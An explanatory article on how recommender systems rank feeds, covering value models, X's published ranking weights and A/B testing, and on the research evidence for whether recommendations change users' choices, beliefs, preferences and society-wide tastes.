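# Recommender systems and the shaping of user preferences

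## What does a recommender system do, and what is it built to maximise?

A recommender system is an algorithm that selects and orders items for a user from a larger set, such as posts, videos, songs, news articles, products or possible partners. Recommender systems fill the home screens of YouTube, Netflix, Spotify and TikTok, and they determine which posts a person sees first on Facebook, Instagram and X (formerly Twitter). Their use grew quickly in the 1990s, as online services spread along with techniques for predicting one customer's taste from the behaviour of others.

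Early social media feeds simply put the newest post on top. According to Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?*, this fails as a platform grows. There are more posts but readers have no more free time, so the newest post is less and less likely to be the most interesting one. Authors who want an audience also learn to flood the feed with posts.

A recommender system needs a standard for ranking items. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi point out in *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges* (2020) that "finding good items" is too broad a task to work with. A designer must first specify the options, what counts as a good recommendation, and how to measure success. An online shop may call a recommendation good if the customer buys the item. A news site may want relevance but measure clicks instead. Social media companies mostly rely on engagement, meaning measured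 behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time.

### The four stages of a feed

Companies guard the details of their recommender systems, but the systems resemble each other. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) draws on company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents to describe the general design, which has four stages: moderation, candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking.

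During moderation, automated filters remove items that the law or the platform's rules forbid, such as nudity or public health misinformation, and flag doubtful ones for lower ranking later. This usually happens once for all users, but every later step depends on the individual user.

Scoring every remaining item carefully for every visitor would take too long, so candidate generation first makes a rough cut, from potentially millions of items to about 500, though the number varies. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that X's 2025 code gathered about 1,700 posts per request. Where people follow accounts, many candidates are new posts from those accounts. Elsewhere, a platform may run a smaller, faster approximation of its ranking model. Much of candidate generation relies on two older techniques.

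A content-based filtering system keeps a description of each item (genre, keywords, topic, length) and builds a profile of the user from the descriptions of items she has liked or watched. It then retrieves items whose descriptions resemble the profile, so someone who watches three videos about sourdough gets a fourth. The method works well for new videos because it needs only a description, not data from earlier viewers. But because it can use only what the descriptions capture, it has trouble telling a good sourdough video from a dull one, and it rarely recommends anything beyond baking.

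Collaborative filtering can recommend items using only how users responded to them, without any information about what the items are. For films, the data form a table with a row for every user, a column for every film, and ratings in a few of the cells. If two users gave similar ratings to the nine films they have both seen, the system predicts that one will rate a tenth film much as the other did. The resulting groups of similar users need not match any category that people recognise. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) takes an example from Milano and colleagues, in which a recent purchase of a novelty sweater may predict more than age or gender does. Collaborative filtering works poorly for new items, which nobody has rated yet, but with enough data about other people it can build a fairly accurate profile of someone it has little data about.

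Most large systems now mix the two. According to the description X (2026) published with its code, one neural network turns a user's features and engagement history into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each post. The system then retrieves the posts whose numbers are closest to the user's.

Ranking then gives each candidate a score and sorts by it. Because each candidate is scored independently, the top ten could all be about the same scandal. Re-ranking corrects for this by adjusting the list as a whole. Instagram's Explore page penalises successive posts from the same author, and YouTube has tested a cap on the number of similar videos in a stretch of the list. But people sometimes want a run of similar items, such as during a breaking news event or after requesting a particular genre of music.

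### The value model

The formula behind the ranking score is the value model. Thorburn and colleagues give a simplified one, with weights chosen for illustration:

Value = 1·Pr(like) + 3·Pr(comment) + 10·Pr(share) + 4·(expected dwell time) − 6·Pr(fake account) − 7·Pr(low-quality news) − 10·Pr(clickbait)

Pr(like) is the probability that this particular user will like this particular post if the platform shows it. Dwell time is how long a person spends looking at an item. Engineers train the models behind these terms on records of past engagement, with accuracy as the only goal. The company decides separately whether a share deserves ten times the weight of a like. The last three terms estimate qualities of the item itself, regardless of who is looking at it. When people say that a platform "optimises for engagement", they mean the first four terms, but no real platform uses those alone.

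Two invented posts show how the formula behaves. Assume that neither comes from a fake account or a low-quality news site.

| Term | Weight | Post A: estimate | Post A: points | Post B: estimate | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Share | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.4 | 1.60 |
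| Clickbait | −10 | 0.05 | −0.50 | 0.10 | −1.00 |
| **Score** | | | **1.76** | | **1.35** |

Post A goes first. Without the clickbait penalty, A would score 2.26 and B 2.35, so B would go first. The predictions about the reader are the same in both cases, and the order changes only because the company has changed its view of what matters. A small change is enough, since any clickbait weight above 1.8 puts A first.

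The table also shows that a weight means little unless you know the usual size of the number it multiplies. Sharing has the largest positive weight, but dwell time accounts for 2.00 of post A's 2.26 positive points, because shares are rare and everybody who sees a post spends some time on it.

Because the formula adds its terms together, enough of one kind of engagement can always make up for the absence of another. Li and Gao (2026) call this engagement fungibility in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*. They rebuilt X's 2023 ranking system in a simulation and tried to reduce the exposure of posts linking to low-credibility sites. Changing the weights had little effect or made matters worse. Holding back amplification until a post had enough predicted replies and quotes worked much better. They treat a reply as a sign of thought and a like as a reflex, though many replies take only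 seconds to type. The result comes from a simulation, not a live feed, but it suggests that arguments about the right weights can overlook how the formula combines the terms.

### X's published ranking code

On 13 August 2026, X published the ranking code for its For You feed together with the weights, so outsiders can check which behaviours a working system rewards. They could not do this with the 2025 code. Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights in it, but each had a default of zero, and its real value was stored elsewhere.

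The basic form matches the illustrative formula. X's own summary reads "Final Score = Σ (weight_i × P(action_i))", a weighted sum of predicted actions. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report on the release, lists the August weights:

| Predicted action of the viewer | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copies the link | 20 |
| Replies, quotes, or sends the post by direct message | 5 each |
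| Follows the author | 4 |
| Shares in the ordinary way | 2 |
| Reposts | 1 |
| Likes | 0.5 |
| Blocks the author | −31.2 |
| Taps "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mutes the author | −58.8 |
| Reports the post | −234 |

The weights multiply the probability that a given viewer will take each action, not the number of likes or reports a post has already collected. After the release many people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a comment to the code the next day to explain the mistake. A report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like. If a viewer has a 5 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.005 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.025 points and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.012.

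The illustrative formula from Thorburn and colleagues subtracts points for what an item is, such as clickbait, while X subtracts points for how the viewer will probably react. X mostly leaves judgements about the item itself to a separate filter, which can remove a post from strangers' feeds but keep it visible to the author's followers. Viewing time also counts for much less on X than in the formula. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, calculates that each expected second of viewing adds 0.004 points, so 125 seconds add as much as a like that is certain to happen.

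These differences would reverse the order of the two invented posts. If a comment counts as a reply, a share counts as an ordinary share, and the dwell figures are in minutes, post B scores 0.70 and post A scores 0.29, because replies now dominate and no weight penalises clickbait itself. Post A would rank first only if X's model also gave post B a higher chance of a "not interested" tap, by about one percentage point. Under these weights, stopping clickbait therefore depends largely on predicting that it will annoy the viewer.

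After the sum, the system adjusts each post's score. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, a third keeps 43.75 per cent, and the share never falls below 25 per cent. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75 per cent. The last step accepts somewhat lower scores to make neighbouring posts more varied. To favour conversation, the system also raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 on original posts when the author and viewer follow each other.

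The weights change over time. The reply weight was 13.5 in 2023. Mick, a user who read the latest code, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December 2026 the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had moved to −55.72. Mick also reports that X had introduced labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. A labelled post earns no points for the behaviour it fishes for. This would be X's closest equivalent to a clickbait penalty, though Mick could not confirm that the final switch was on.

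Published weights are limited evidence. The probabilities come from a large neural network that learns from engagement histories, and X writes that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. The code therefore doesn't show why a given post gets a high predicted chance of a reply. Bekavac and Mayer add that outsiders cannot confirm that a company runs the code it discloses.

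### A/B testing

Companies usually rely on A/B tests to help choose the weights. Engineers divide users at random into groups, give each group a different version of the system, and compare the groups on some metric. Because the division is random, a difference in the metric comes from the difference between the versions, provided the groups are large enough. The company adopts the version that scores better and tests the next change against it.

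Repeated many times, the procedure works like selective breeding. If each adopted change raises time on the app by half a per cent, twenty of them raise it by about ten per cent. Engineers don't need to intend any particular result or know why a version won. Benefits and harms to users that the metric misses have no effect on which changes are adopted.

On any given visit, then, a recommender puts the posts with the highest value-model scores near the top. Over months, the company adjusts the value model to raise whatever it tracks. Thorburn and colleagues report that some companies, including Google and LinkedIn, use algorithms to choose weights that improve one overriding metric outside the formula, such as retention (whether people keep coming back). Features that seem to hold back the pursuit of engagement may also serve it. A penalty on repetitive posts may survive because readers dislike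 repetition, and Brown notes that variety typically helps long-term engagement too. The test does not show whether a rise in engagement leaves anyone better off unless the company measures that as well.

Testing also means that a system may not have a single formula at a given moment. In X's code, production weights can differ between experiment groups, so two people who open the app at the same time can get feeds ranked differently. Because few users will know this, Milano and colleagues class A/B testing among the ethical problems of recommender systems. They say it exposes users to a risk of harm even when no harm follows.

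### Signals, choices and preferences

Value models and A/B tests both depend on signals from users. Implicit signals are by-products of using the app, such as how long someone watched a video, which links they opened and what they scrolled past. Explicit signals are actions people take to express a view, such as answering a survey or tapping "not interested". The Future of Free Speech's *Recommendation System Explainer* (2025) also counts likes and searches as explicit. But a like is often a message to the author rather than a request for similar posts, as when someone likes a friend's post about a funeral to show sympathy.

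Everybody produces implicit signals all the time, so they are far more plentiful than explicit ones. X shows a survey in the twelfth slot of its feed, but only on some visits. An explicit signal can still carry a lot of weight. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, a commentary on the 2023 code, welcomed the high weight on negative feedback because it lets people improve their feeds with a little effort, but said clearer controls would be far better.

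A company wants to learn a person's preferences from these signals, meaning their disposition to favour one option over another. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that behaviour alone cannot settle what someone prefers. Someone watching a smoker light a cigarette cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or ashamed of having bought another pack.

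Brown applies the argument to a feed. A user scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. She may enjoy such videos and want more, or this one may have caught her eye even though she thinks watching such things is a waste of time. She may be watching because she hates it, or her spouse may have started talking to her. The log contains the same twelve seconds in every case.

Some of these ambiguities are less serious than others. Interruptions by spouses affect all kinds of video, so their effect averages out over thousands of views. Hate-watching may show up in other signals, such as a mute. Eye-catching videos that a viewer regrets watching are a harder problem, because the error repeats. If flashy videos stop her scrolling every time, more data will reinforce the system's mistaken inference that she wants them.

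Like behaviour, surveys are an imperfect measure of what people want. People rarely answer them, and when they do, they may describe the person they would like to be. Brown also cites the psychologist Paul Slovic's finding that some preferences form only when people are asked about them, in which case a survey partly creates the preferences it measures.

A last distinction matters for any claim that feeds change people. Milano and colleagues write that recommender systems "shape user preferences and guide choices", and these are separate effects. In the standard economic model a person picks, from a menu of available options, the option *a* with the highest expected utility:

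EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*a*, *s*)

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, *p*(*s*) is how probable the person thinks that state is, and *u*(*a*, *s*) is how much she would value the outcome of *a* in that state. Her choice can change because the menu, her beliefs (*p*), or her preferences (*u*) changed.

A user's clicks can change without her preferences changing. Suppose a woman who used to read about politics now mostly opens posts about home renovation. The feed may have stopped showing her political posts, so she picks the best of what is left. Or a post may have convinced her that insulation would pay for itself in three years, in which case she has a new belief but still wants lower bills, as she always did. Or she may have come to care about houses for their own sake, and only in this case has her preference changed. Her clicks look the same in all three cases. To tell them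 apart, a researcher would have to show her political posts again, correct anything false she had picked up about insulation, and see what she opens.

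## How can recommendations change what a person wants?

The woman whose clicks shifted from politics to home renovation may have had less politics to choose from, learned something about insulation, or acquired a new interest. Recommendations can bring about all three. People can learn from a recommendation that a film or podcast exists and why they might enjoy it, without any change in what they enjoy. Recommendations may also change what people enjoy. People can grow to like what they see often, move their opinion towards a displayed rating, or form a habit, so that watching today makes them want to watch tomorrow.

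Experiments on many platforms have found that recommendations change what people choose. It is much harder to show that recommendations change preferences, because a researcher has to find a difference that remains after the recommendations stop.

### Finding out about an item

Researchers at the University of Minnesota run MovieLens, a website where people rate films and get recommendations for others. A recommendation draws a user's attention to a film and also indicates that the system predicts she will like it. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) separated these effects with a field experiment that randomly assigned films to different treatments for each user. They also asked users what they expected of films they had not seen. Recommendations increased viewing by more than the extra attention could explain. The recommendations also reduced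 users' uncertainty about the films, and users' beliefs helped explain what they watched.

In the expected-utility formula, these recommendations changed *p*(*s*), the user's estimate of how a film would turn out. The result can be explained without any change in *u*, her taste in films. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the recommendations changed choices and beliefs, but it provides no evidence about whether they changed preferences.

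*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that altered the recommendations of roughly eight million Netflix users for five weeks. The researchers randomly divided the users into eight groups of about a million. They showed each group more titles from one category, such as unscripted shows, and made room by showing some randomly chosen titles from other categories less often. Then they worked out where the lost viewing went. If the less visible titles lose 100 plays and one drama gains eight, the "diversion ratio" to that drama is 0.08.

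The team checked a statistical model of viewing against these ratios, and its predictions correlated 0.86 with them. In the model, recommending a title to an average user roughly triples the chance that she watches it on a given day. That chance starts out tiny, since Netflix offers about 7,000 titles in the United States. Who gets the recommendation matters much more. The researchers compared users who received a recommendation for a title with average users who did not. They attribute 51 per cent of the difference in viewing to the system picking people who were more likely to watch anyway, 42 per cent to those people's stronger response to a recommendation, and only 7 per cent to the exposure itself.

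They also simulated replacing the whole system, without testing this on real users. In the simulation, engagement fell by 4 per cent with a standard algorithm from ten years earlier, 12 per cent with a list of the most popular titles and 16 per cent with random titles.

The experiment shows that visibility changes choices, but it doesn't show that preferences changed, because the researchers compared viewing while the altered recommendations were still in place. Their model does let a user's tastes depend on what she has already watched. But if she watches a sports film and then three sports series, she may have developed an interest in sport from the film or had it all along. Zielnicki and colleagues say they were more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating these two explanations.

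### Growing to like the familiar

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, invented Chinese-style characters and photographs of strangers, some only once and others as many as 25 times. The more often people had seen an item, the more favourably they judged it, although they had learned nothing else about it. Psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect.

A feed repeatedly shows people the same presenters, songs and jokes in different videos, which probably makes them fonder of at least some of these. But Zajonc used things that his participants had no opinion about, and few videos are like that. Repetition can also shift preferences in the opposite direction. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, cite evidence that people who receive very similar recommendations soon get bored with them.

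### Anchoring on a displayed rating

In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who had seen a high number gave higher estimates, even though they knew the number was random. A number that pulls a later judgement towards itself is called an anchor.

Many recommender systems show a predicted rating beside an item. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley and colleagues (2003) asked people to rate films they had already rated. People mostly repeated their earlier ratings when they saw no prediction. When they saw a prediction one point above or below their earlier rating, they tended to move towards it. They could also tell when a system was manipulating its predictions.

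Those people were remembering films from the past, and memories may be easy to sway. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, therefore tested people who had just watched something for the first time. An earlier workshop paper by the same team, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), describes the experiments in detail.

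In Study 1, 206 people watched an episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it on a scale from 1 to 5. Most of them saw a rating that a recommender system had supposedly predicted for them, either before or after the episode. The researchers had made the number up, and it was always 1.5 or 4.5. Some participants also read that the system was in an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative. A control group of 29 people saw no prediction and gave the episode an average of 3.22. The other groups gave these averages:

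| Displayed rating | Before the episode | After the episode | Before the episode, with a warning that the system was unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 3.48 | 3.43 | 3.08 |
| 1.5 | 2.78 | 2.88 | 2.83 |
| Difference | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

Without the warning, the fake rating clearly had an effect, with a difference of 0.70. With the warning, the difference was 0.25, small enough to be chance, and Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that people discount a system they have less reason to trust. That is plausible, but Study 1 supports it only weakly, because each group had only about thirty people. The gap between the two differences has a standard error of roughly 0.35, so it could also be chance.

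Study 2 used real predictions from a collaborative filtering system, which picked an unfamiliar show for each of 197 people. Each person then saw the system's prediction, a number 1.5 points too high, a number 1.5 points too low, or no number. People who saw the inflated number rated their show 0.40 points above the real prediction on average, and people who saw the deflated one rated it 0.12 below. Showing the accurate prediction had no effect, since people who saw it rated their show 0.13 above the prediction and the control group rated theirs 0.14 above. Each point of distortion therefore shifted people's ratings by about a sixth of a point. In a third study, in which people rated jokes, the effect grew in proportion to the distortion.

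The ratings of people who saw the number after the episode shifted nearly as much as those of people who saw it before, even though they had already finished watching. Adomavicius and colleagues infer that the anchor affects people while they are forming their answers. If so, it changes how they report the experience rather than the experience itself. It could still change their preferences if those are of the kind Slovic described, which form only when somebody asks. The researchers collected ratings immediately after viewing and did not check whether people who had seen 4.5 were more likely to watch a second episode.

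Even if anchoring distorts only the ratings people report, and not their preferences, it corrupts the data that a recommender learns from. If a system predicts 4.5 for a show that a viewer would have given a 3, and her rating rises by a sixth of a star for each star of overprediction, she gives it 3.25. The system's measured error shrinks from 1.5 to 1.25, so it appears more accurate than it is, and it stores a rating that partly reflects its own prediction. A seller who can raise the displayed prediction benefits from both the higher prediction and the higher ratings that follow. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, by the same researchers, found that graphical displays cause less of this bias than numerical ones, but no display tested removed it.

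### Forming a habit

Economists call a good habit-forming if consuming it now makes a person want more of it later. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested for this in about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. An app recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, the researchers paid each person in a randomly chosen group $50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use.

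While the payments lasted, this group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a drop of 39 per cent. In the three weeks after the payments ended, the group still used them for 19 minutes a day less, about a third of the original effect. In the three weeks after that, the difference was 12 minutes a day, about a fifth. This is what we would expect if using the apps one day makes people want to use them more the next.

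Habit may not explain all of this. Three weeks away from Instagram may change what someone believes, for example if she discovers that she sleeps better. The apps' recommender systems also kept running, and after three weeks with less behaviour to learn from, they may have shown users a duller feed.

The payments changed how much people used the apps, whatever the recommender was showing them. The experiment therefore supports one step in the argument, that if recommendations raise use, some of the extra use may persist as habit. Such a habit can form without changing a person's other tastes. Someone may want to open YouTube more often but like cooking videos no more than before.

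Some randomly chosen participants could also set daily limits on their own use. Access to this tool cut use by 22 minutes a day without any payment for using less, so many of them apparently wanted to use the apps less than they did. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song use an economic model to estimate that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use.

### How small shifts could add up

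Dean and Morgenstern model a person's taste mathematically, as something that shifts a little with every recommendation. They describe the person by a list of numbers *p* and an item by a list *v*. In the simplest interesting case, each list has two numbers, say one for home renovation and one for politics. Each list is scaled so that the squares of its numbers add up to one, so only the balance between the numbers matters. The person's affinity for the item is *p*·*v*, the sum of the products of matching numbers. It ranges from 1 for a perfect match through 0 for indifference to −1 for the strongest dislike.

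When she sees the item, her taste moves from *p* to

*p* + η(*p*·*v*)*v*

and the model then rescales the result to length one. The number η sets how impressionable she is. If she likes the item, her taste moves towards it, and the more she likes it the further it moves. If she dislikes the item, *p*·*v* is negative and her taste moves away.

Take a woman with *p* = (0.5, 0.866), who has some interest in renovation and more in politics. A feed shows her a pure renovation video, *v* = (1, 0), and η is 0.5. Her affinity for it is 0.5, so the formula adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to her first number and gives (0.75, 0.866). This list is 1.146 long. Dividing by that length leaves (0.655, 0.756), so her affinity for renovation has gone from 0.50 to about 0.65. If the feed keeps showing her renovation videos, she ends up with hardly any interest in politics:

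| Renovation videos seen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affinity for renovation | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Affinity for politics | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

The change is so fast because each video divides the ratio of her second number to her first by 1 + η, here 1.5. Someone who began with an affinity for renovation of only 0.1 would reach 0.99 after ten videos. If people become less impressionable with time, so that η shrinks with each video, their preferences change more slowly but end up the same.

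A system can therefore earn nearly perfect ratings without identifying what a user originally liked best, since repetition will bring her taste to whatever it picked. Dean and Morgenstern measure a system's failure by its regret, the total amount by which affinity falls short of a perfect 1. In the example, the shortfalls are 0.50, 0.35, 0.21 and so on, and their total levels off at about 1.26 however long she keeps watching. The total would also be finite for any other item she likes at all. If each user repeatedly gets the nearest available item, people whose tastes started out slightly different all converge on the same item, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

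They also show that a system could avoid this by choosing at random among items on different sides of a person's taste, with the probabilities set so that the items' pulls on her taste roughly cancel out. This requires knowing her initial taste, but the system can learn her taste only by showing her items, and in this model every item shown changes it.

How much of this applies to real people depends on assumptions that the paper does not test. Nobody in the model gets bored. A person with an affinity of exactly zero never moves, so the model cannot represent someone who discovers jazz at forty. The rescaling also makes interests compete, although real interests can grow together. The woman's interest in politics collapses because her list must keep length one, even though she has seen nothing to put her off politics. Most importantly, η = 0.5 is an illustrative number. With η = 0.001 she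 would need about 550 videos to get from 0.50 to 0.71, the point at which she likes both subjects equally, and an occasional political video could easily reverse the change.

### Retraining on the changed behaviour

So far the feed has shown one thing regardless of what she does. A real system records her reaction, retrains, and chooses again. If her affinity for renovation rises from 0.50 to 0.79, a system that models her tastes as fixed will treat the increase as better information about what she always liked, and will show her more renovation. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) analyses when this kind of feedback loop grows without limit.

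In one simulation, a user has a level of interest in each item, which can be any positive or negative number. This level determines the probability of a click, which is 50 per cent at an interest of 0, 73 per cent at 1 and 27 per cent at −1. Each time the system shows an item, a click raises the interest by a small step and the absence of a click lowers it by the same step. (For some items the step is negative, so a click lowers the interest and the absence of a click raises it.) With a step of 0.01 and a starting interest of 1, the average change per showing is 0.01 × (0.73 − 0.27), or 0.0046. As interest rises, clicks become more likely and the rise speeds up. After about 500 showings, the average path reaches an interest of 5, where the user clicks 99 times in 100. For a user who starts at −1, interest falls at the same average rate.

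Jiang and colleagues call a person's interest in an item degenerate when it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. They prove that this happens under fairly mild conditions if the system keeps showing the item forever. Roughly, the conditions are that interest above some threshold always has a chance of rising, and interest below it always has a chance of falling. Even a system that picks items at random will make interest degenerate, though slowly.

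How quickly a user's interests change depends on how the recommender chooses items. One simulation compared five methods for a user who sees five items at a time over 5,000 rounds. Random choice changed interests most slowly. Two standard learning algorithms that sometimes try uncertain items were faster, and a system with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests was faster still. The fastest system ranked items by how strongly a click would reinforce interest in them, which also produces the most clicks in the long run. (Whether real systems have an incentive to do this is a separate question.) With every method except random choice, both the feed and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the same five items. Better prediction of a user's interests therefore speeds up this narrowing.

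Adding some randomness to the rankings usually slows the process, but can speed it up by helping the system find the items that reinforce themselves most. Jiang and colleagues consider a steady supply of new items more promising, because it would let a system limit how often anyone sees each one. This may help less than it appears to, because the researchers allow an "item" to be a whole category. If a user's interest attaches to renovation in general, a thousand new renovation videos are a thousand more showings of the same item. The limit would have to apply to the category, which someone halfway through building a kitchen might not want.

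All of this assumes that clicking on an item strengthens a person's interest in it and that ignoring an item weakens it. If people tire of what they click on, the loop can correct itself. Jiang and colleagues used no data from real users, so their result shows what would happen to people who fit the assumption, but not how many people do.

### What remains when the recommendations stop

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (David Holtz and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on Spotify in which two randomly chosen groups were recommended podcasts. One group got podcasts matched to their music listening, and the other got podcasts that were popular with people of similar age and background. Personalised recommendations raised podcast listening by 29 per cent and reduced the variety of podcasts the average listener played by 12 per cent. On its own, this result again shows only that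 people choose differently when they are offered different things.

But listening also changed in parts of the app that the experiment had not touched. Someone who finds a podcast through a recommendation and later plays it from her own library is choosing it without a prompt, which is better evidence of a lasting effect than a click on the recommendation. The change could still come from awareness rather than a change in taste, since people who discover a series will go back for the next episode, and they may have been inclined to enjoy it from the start.

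A large experiment in China followed people for longer. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign by a short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. For about a week in the spring of 2022, the platform promoted videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and they should go to bed. The ranking system gave these videos a small bonus between one and five in the morning for a random 10 per cent of users. The bonus ended once a user had received one of the videos. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

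The reminder, a single video of under thirty seconds, had the opposite of its intended effect. In the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher in the group with the bonus, and total use was 2.18 per cent higher. Only 18 per cent of that group had received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The researchers estimate that late-night use nearly doubled among people who got one because of the bonus.

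After the campaign ended, total use stayed 0.8 to 1.0 per cent higher for six weeks before the difference faded. Late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues attribute the behaviour that continued after the bonus ended to a change in the recommender, although it appears to pass the test for a changed preference. They argue that the platform had been showing some users less celebrity entertainment than they would have liked, and had too little data to detect this. The reminders generated that data, and the system updated its estimates of what these users liked. Afterwards their feeds contained a larger share of games, anime, sport and celebrity videos and a smaller share of books, cars and news. Categories that had tended to go with celebrity videos before the campaign gained the most. Time spent on live streams, which this recommender does not rank,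 did not change.

If that is right, the users' tastes stayed the same, and the lasting change was in the platform's information about them. The experiment would then show a feedback loop in a real feed and a change in users' choices, but no change in their preferences.

The evidence for this account is suggestive but incomplete. Luo and colleagues point out that the share of celebrity videos grew most for users who had previously seen a moderate number of them, as expected if the system had the most to learn about those users. But the differences between the groups are small and could be noise. Users also became more likely to watch the videos they were served in almost every category. The researchers attribute this to better selection of videos within each category, but acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out that users became more attached to the platform in general.

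A habit of staying up late could also explain part of the pattern, since late-night use held up for longer than total use did. The researchers doubt that habit could change the mix of topics so systematically. But the ranking system takes the time of day into account, so people who watch more at night may get a different mix for that reason alone. After the campaign, the two groups' feeds still differed even though they had the same algorithm, because it had learned different things about them. If the platform had erased what it learned from the treated users during the campaign, any remaining late-night viewing would have been much stronger evidence that the users themselves had changed.

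## What happens to tastes and opinions across a whole society?

Recommendations can add variety to what each person reads while making a society's reading more uniform. Suppose six readers each buy four novels a year by their favourite author, and each has a different favourite. A bookshop then starts recommending two of the six authors, A and B, to everybody. Each reader replaces two of her usual purchases with one novel by A and one by B.

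| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authors each person reads | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| Authors any two readers have in common | 0 | 2 |
| Combined sales of A and B | 8 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Sales of each other author | 4 | 2 |
| Gini coefficient of sales | 0 | 0.33 |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 when all authors sell equally and close to 1 when one author makes nearly all the sales. Every reader in the example now reads more authors than before, but four of the six authors have lost half their sales.

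Daniel Fleder and Kartik Hosanagar showed in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009) how ordinary recommenders could have this effect. Their mathematical model and simulations assumed that shoppers' tastes stay fixed and that recommending a product makes a shopper more likely to buy it. Collaborative filtering learns from past sales and ratings, so it rarely picks a product that few people have bought, even for a shopper who would love it. Products with an early lead therefore get more recommendations, which extend the lead.

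A shop that recommends its current bestseller can make one of two equally good books outsell the other. Suppose a quarter of buyers take whatever the shop recommends and the rest split evenly between the two books. The leading book ends up with 62.5 per cent of sales, with 37.5 points from buyers who ignore the recommendation and 25 from those who follow it. Which book leads may depend on the first few customers.

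In a 2018 experiment by Dokyun Lee and Hosanagar on a real retail site, collaborative filtering made each customer's purchases more varied but made the purchases of all customers together less varied (cited in Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*).

The Spotify podcast experiment found the reverse. Personalised recommendations made each listener's podcasts less varied but increased the variety across all listeners by about 6 per cent. The comparison groups probably explain much of the difference. Lee and Hosanagar compared recommendations with no recommendations, whereas the Spotify experiment compared personalised recommendations with popular podcasts. A personalised list will usually vary more from person to person than a list of popular podcasts.

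### The same songs in eight worlds

Items can also become popular because people see what others have chosen. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested this with 14,341 people, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided these people among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

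Downloads were spread less evenly across songs in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no download counts. The worlds also produced different hits, although they had the same songs and similar listeners. Songs that did best in the group without counts rarely flopped in the worlds, and the worst rarely became hits, but almost any other result was possible.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, with eight worlds each time. The first time, they placed the songs in a random order for each person. The second time, they sorted the songs by downloads for everyone who saw the counts, and success became more unequal and less predictable. The second version changed two things, because a song at the top of a list attracts more listeners even if they ignore the count beside it. Feeds often combine ranking and visible counts in the same way. But nothing in the experiment was personalised,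 so it is a better guide to charts and trending lists than to a feed like TikTok's.

### Simulated markets

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates a system that repeatedly retrains on behaviour it has influenced. The 100 simulated users have fixed tastes, and each consumes one item per round without ever repeating one. They know nearly all of the value they would get from each item, but they are strongly drawn to the top of the list. An item in tenth place has to look more than six times as good as the first item before a user will choose it.

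The researchers compared several common methods with random recommendations and with an ideal system that knew everyone's tastes. When they trained each system only once, users with similar profiles consumed more of the same items than they would have under the ideal system, but only briefly. When the systems retrained every round, this excess kept growing for every method except random choice, without making users any better off. Users who got less out of the items generally shared more of them with the user most similar to them, which could mean that the systems served people with unusual tastes badly.

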